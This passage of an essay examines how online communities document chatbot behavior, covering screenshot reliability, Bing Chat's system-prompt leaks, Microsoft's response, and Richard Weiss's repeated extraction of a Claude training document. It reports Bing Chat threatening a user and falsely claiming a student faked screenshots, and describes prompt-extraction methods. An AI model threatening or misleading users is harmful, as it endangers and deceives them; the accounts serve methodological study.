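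Even then, a screenshot was weak evidence, since anyone could alter the page in a browser. The shared faults are better evidence, especially in the earliest posts, because once the style became famous, a forger could copy it or ask another chatbot to.

The screenshots also varied in how much of the conversation they included. One commenter quoted from a New York Times reporter's long conversation with the chatbot and included the reporter's question, which asked for the "ultimate fantasy" of its "shadow self" in what he called a completely hypothetical scenario. The chatbot's list of destructive acts is still striking, but readers can see that he had asked for something dark. Without the question, the same list would have looked like a spontaneous threat.

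In *Feature Request to OpenAI*, LessWrong users asked for a share button in ChatGPT as an alternative to screenshots, so that readers could check whether its replies were authentic. One commenter calculated whether a screenshot could carry the conversation as data hidden in its background colors, and concluded that image compression would probably destroy the data. A hash of the input would need much less space, but would make it hard to prove that the prompt matched the picture. OpenAI later introduced share links, and a commenter considered the request closed.

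People don't always post a conversation link, even when one exists. The subreddit r/ChatGPT used to put an automatic comment under posts, asking anyone who had shared a screenshot to reply with the link or the prompt. It is unclear whether it still does, and there seems to be no count of how many posters complied. Posters could also comply by giving only the prompt, which doesn't show the earlier turns or prove that the chatbot's reply is real.

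Janus and the other well-known explorers on X don't appear to have published a policy on when to include a log or describe the context. Some of their posts may include both, but readers can't assume that there was nothing relevant to disclose when a post leaves them out. By contrast, the website Infinite Backrooms publishes long logs of language models talking to each other.

### Prompts and system prompts

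Explorers usually show the message just before a strange reply, because the reply makes little sense without it. Earlier text is harder to recover. According to the code-sharing page *loom*, even Loom lets users change a "hidden memory" separately at each point in the tree, so a finished branch may not contain everything the model received.

Users tried to recover Bing Chat's system prompt by asking for it. A Stanford student, Kevin Liu, got the chatbot to print what looked like its instructions. When users later showed the chatbot an article about this, it replied in several conversations that Liu had faked his screenshots, according to Ars Technica (2023). Those replies were not evidence that he had, because the chatbot had no record of Liu's conversation.

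The LessWrong commenters had a more useful argument about whether the leaked prompt was real. One skeptic called it fake because it mentioned abilities that the chatbot could not have. Another commenter had obtained it many times without the chatbot searching the web, and had seen it change a few days earlier when Microsoft updated Bing, which a text memorized in training would not have done. The skeptic then conceded that the leaks weren't entirely fake, but insisted that they were useless because they weren't entirely real or complete either. For example, if the leaked prompt named the underlying model as GPT-4, that could have come from the real prompt or from the chatbot making the same guess as everyone else.

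A third commenter proposed asking for the prompt in different ways and seeing which parts varied. This is sensible because the model can copy text that is in its context but has to invent anything else afresh each time. The same commenter had earlier got only a summary of one part, a sample conversation with a "Human A", and had promised to try again the next day in case it was a hallucination. Few people who post a surprising result say in advance that they will try to disprove it. The repeat worked, and the chatbot gave the exact wording in an encoded form.

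### Model versions and settings

People who write with base models tend to name the model, as janus, Gwern and the publisher of *First Cloth* all did. In 2020, Gwern also said that nearly all the demonstrations used the default GPT-3 without additional training. This mattered because a version trained on poetry would be expected to write better poems, and Gwern had used such versions of GPT-2 before.

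Users of Bing Chat couldn't name the model because Microsoft had said only that it was more powerful than ChatGPT. For weeks, people drew conclusions about training methods from its behavior without knowing which model it was. One LessWrong commenter argued at length that it was GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback, then reported an anonymous tip that it wasn't GPT-4, and later added that the original guess had been confirmed.

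Explorers report sampling settings less often than model names in their posts. OpenAI disclosed how it had limited the choice of tokens for GPT-2. One commenter on the Bing screenshots suggested that Microsoft publish the random seed for each conversation. The seed would not have been enough to repeat a conversation, because Bing Chat also put web search results into its context. By the following week, those results could include articles about the original conversation.

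### Independent repetition

Ars Technica asked Marvin von Hagen, a user whom the chatbot had threatened after he tweeted its rules, to run another conversation, which produced "slightly different but similar results". More reporters could do this. The second conversation shows that the first wasn't a fluke, but it is weaker evidence about other users, because the chatbot could look von Hagen up and find that he had published its instructions.

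The best independent evidence is a Microsoft forum thread that predates the scandal. *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) drew attention to the thread, which dates from 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out. In it, a user in India complained that a new Bing chat mode had been rude, and the quoted replies have the same quarrelsome style as the later screenshots. The user couldn't have been copying famous screenshots because none existed yet. Microsoft's forum has since gone offline, and only an archived copy remains.

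The thread also contains evidence against Microsoft's account. Mikhail Parakhin, who worked on Bing at Microsoft, wrote that the chatbot had been running in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". At least one person had given that kind of feedback on Microsoft's site. Parakhin may not have seen it, but the case shows why a company's statement that nobody has complained is poor evidence that nothing went wrong.

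Some LessWrong commenters ran their own tests and reported rough counts. One tried another commenter's idea in about five conversations, telling Bing Chat that reading a certain actor's name would endanger them and then provoking it to see if it would use the name against them. In most of the conversations its replies became irritated and it ended the chat, but it never wrote the name. With no hits in five runs, the true rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, so the test can't rule much out. It is still more useful than a screenshot of one angry reply, because the commenter also reported the attempts that failed to produce the name.

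Another commenter got a defensive reply after only about four conversations, without trying to provoke one. The chance of seeing such a reply in four conversations would be 4 per cent if it happened in one conversation in 100, and 59 per cent if it happened in one in five. Taken alone, the comment therefore favors the higher rate by about 15 to 1. But the evidence is weaker than that, because someone whose four conversations had all been pleasant would have had little reason to comment. A third commenter saw the chatbot delete a half-finished story and say it no longer wanted to discuss the topic, but hadn't been able to make it happen again.

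In a review a week after the launch, Microsoft partly supported what users had reported. It acknowledged that after 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive or reply in a tone the company hadn't intended, but thought that this took a lot of prompting and that most people wouldn't see it. Neither Microsoft nor the people who posted screenshots gave a rate of such replies.

### Richard Weiss and the soul document

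A strong informal report from late 2025 settled the kind of question that the Bing commenters had left open. On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, Richard Weiss asked it for its system prompt. He was used to Claude models inventing sections near the start of the prompt, but in various attempts Opus 4.5 included a section called "soul_overview" that seemed too specific to be invented, he wrote in a LessWrong post quoted in *Claude 4.5 Opus’ Soul Document* (Willison, 2025).

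Weiss first considered whether the model had made the text up. He regenerated the reply ten times and got the same text each time, apart from one dropped parenthetical remark. This persuaded him to investigate further, and he eventually recovered a document of about 14,000 tokens describing the character and values Anthropic wanted Claude to have. He concluded that Anthropic had used the document to train the model, and that it wasn't part of the system prompt.

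A rough calculation with hypothetical figures shows why the repetition was so informative. If a model is inventing a 300-token passage and has a 90 per cent chance of choosing the same token as last time at each step, it will reproduce the whole passage about once in 50 trillion attempts. If it has memorized the passage and gets each token right 99.99 per cent of the time, it will reproduce it in 97 per cent of attempts. The gap is so wide that even a few repeats can distinguish a memorized passage from an invented one.

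The argument depends on the sampling settings. At a temperature of 0, a model repeats invented text almost as consistently as memorized text, so identical replies to one conversation would prove little. The evidence is stronger because the section had turned up in more than one attempt and Weiss compared the results. Text that stays the same across attempts could still be wrong, because the model might have learned a garbled version and repeated the same errors every time, which resampling would not reveal.

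Only Anthropic could settle that, and it did so unusually fast. Willison had seen Weiss's post but "didn't want to report on it since it was unconfirmed". He wrote about it on 2 December 2025, after Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that the company had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning, where a model learns from example texts. She added that Anthropic was still revising the document and that the extracted versions "aren't always completely accurate", though most were "pretty faithful" to the original.

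Some press coverage kept to what Askell had confirmed. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model’s ‘Soul’* reported that the text was "based on a real document" but did not attribute every sentence to Anthropic.

Anthropic published the full document, now called a constitution, on 21 January 2026. According to Willison's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), it is more than 35,000 tokens long, about two and a half times the length of the text Weiss recovered. We can't use it to measure how accurate the extraction was, because a passage that appears in only one of the two texts could be an error by the model or a later revision by Anthropic.

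Weiss's claim was also well suited to his method. He wanted to know whether a particular text existed, so he needed agreement between runs, which one person can collect in an evening. That agreement would not have supported a claim that the document made Claude kinder or more cautious.

### The explorers' defense

Some of the reasons explorers have for working informally are good. But a reason not to measure how often a behavior occurs often doesn't justify leaving out the conversation log, and people on both sides of the argument tend to conflate the two.

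The communities' best argument is that exploration shows what is worth testing. Gwern compared prompting GPT-3 to coaching "a superintelligent cat", which will do a trick perfectly once and ignore you the next time, and argued that official tests had underestimated the model because their prompts were badly chosen. On one test of word meanings, GPT-3 scored below chance in OpenAI's paper, but better prompts raised the score above 70 per cent. Reynolds and McDonell found that, for translation from French, OpenAI's prompt with ten examples worked worse than a simple prompt with none, apparently because the model continued the examples as if they were a story.

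In both cases, people who had spent a long time playing with the model knew something its makers had missed. They convinced others by publishing prompts that anyone could run and score. An explorer who has just found something odd can fairly leave it to someone else to measure how often it happens, but the log then matters more, because that person will need the exact prompt and the earlier turns.

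Explorers can also point out that nobody can repeat a long conversation exactly. After 50 turns, small differences in the model's replies will have led the user to write different messages. Exact repetition is even harder on the Discord servers where janus and others talk to several models at once, with other people joining in. This is a good reason for not reporting how often the whole conversation would end the same way. But the log is the only evidence of a conversation that can't be repeated, and a tester who has it can still replay the last turn to measure how often the model gives that reply.

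Another argument is that averages hide rare behavior. One LessWrong commenter defended the Bing screenshots against the complaint that users had coaxed the chatbot into hostility, arguing that it was being "poked rather than programmed". The commenter said that its reactions were distinctive and consistent, and that the same messages would not have produced anything similar from ChatGPT or Claude. An average over all of Bing's conversations, most of them presumably about shopping or the weather, would not have shown these reactions.

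That is right about the average over all conversations. But the claim compares three chatbots given the same messages, so someone could have tested it by sending each message to each chatbot 20 times and counting the hostile replies. They could have used the commenter's description of what triggers the hostility to choose which conversations to sample, though the results would have applied only to those conversations. A behavior's rarity justifies not estimating how often ordinary users see it, but not leaving out the number of attempts, which matters more the rarer the behavior is.

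Privacy can justify withholding a log. People tell chatbots about their health and their families, and a log from a shared Discord server contains messages from other people who may not have agreed to publication. An explorer can still redact the log or show it to a trusted checker. They can also report the date, the model and the number of tries, since these reveal nothing personal.

People probably leave out details more often because recording them takes effort than because of any of these arguments. Most explorers post for pleasure, and the missing details become a problem when other people cite a post as evidence, sometimes years later.

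### Norms by community

The ratings in the table are rough because they are based on only the few examples above. "No evidence" means that neither a rule nor a clear habit was found, though some members may well do better than their community's rating.

| Norm | Base-model writers | LessWrong posts about chatbots | r/aigreentext | r/ChatGPT | Explorers on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full log | Occasional; *First Cloth* includes the whole tree | Occasional; screenshots and excerpts are common | Direct screenshot expected | Link or prompt requested in the past; compliance unknown | No stated policy found |
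| Number of tries | Occasional, often as a rough ratio | Occasional; Weiss and some Bing commenters gave counts | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Disclosure of edits | Common, but seldom marked word by word | Occasional | Colors separate the model's text from the user's | No evidence | No evidence |
| Prompt and system prompt | Opening prompt often given; hidden text seldom | Last message usually shown; system prompt only if someone extracts it | User's opening visible in the screenshot | Prompt requested as an alternative to a link | No evidence |
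| Model and settings | Model customary; settings occasional | Model given if known; settings occasional | Playground required; settings unknown | No evidence | No evidence |
| Independent repetition | No evidence | Occasional, mostly by commenters | No evidence | No evidence | Occasional; von Hagen repeated his test for Ars Technica |
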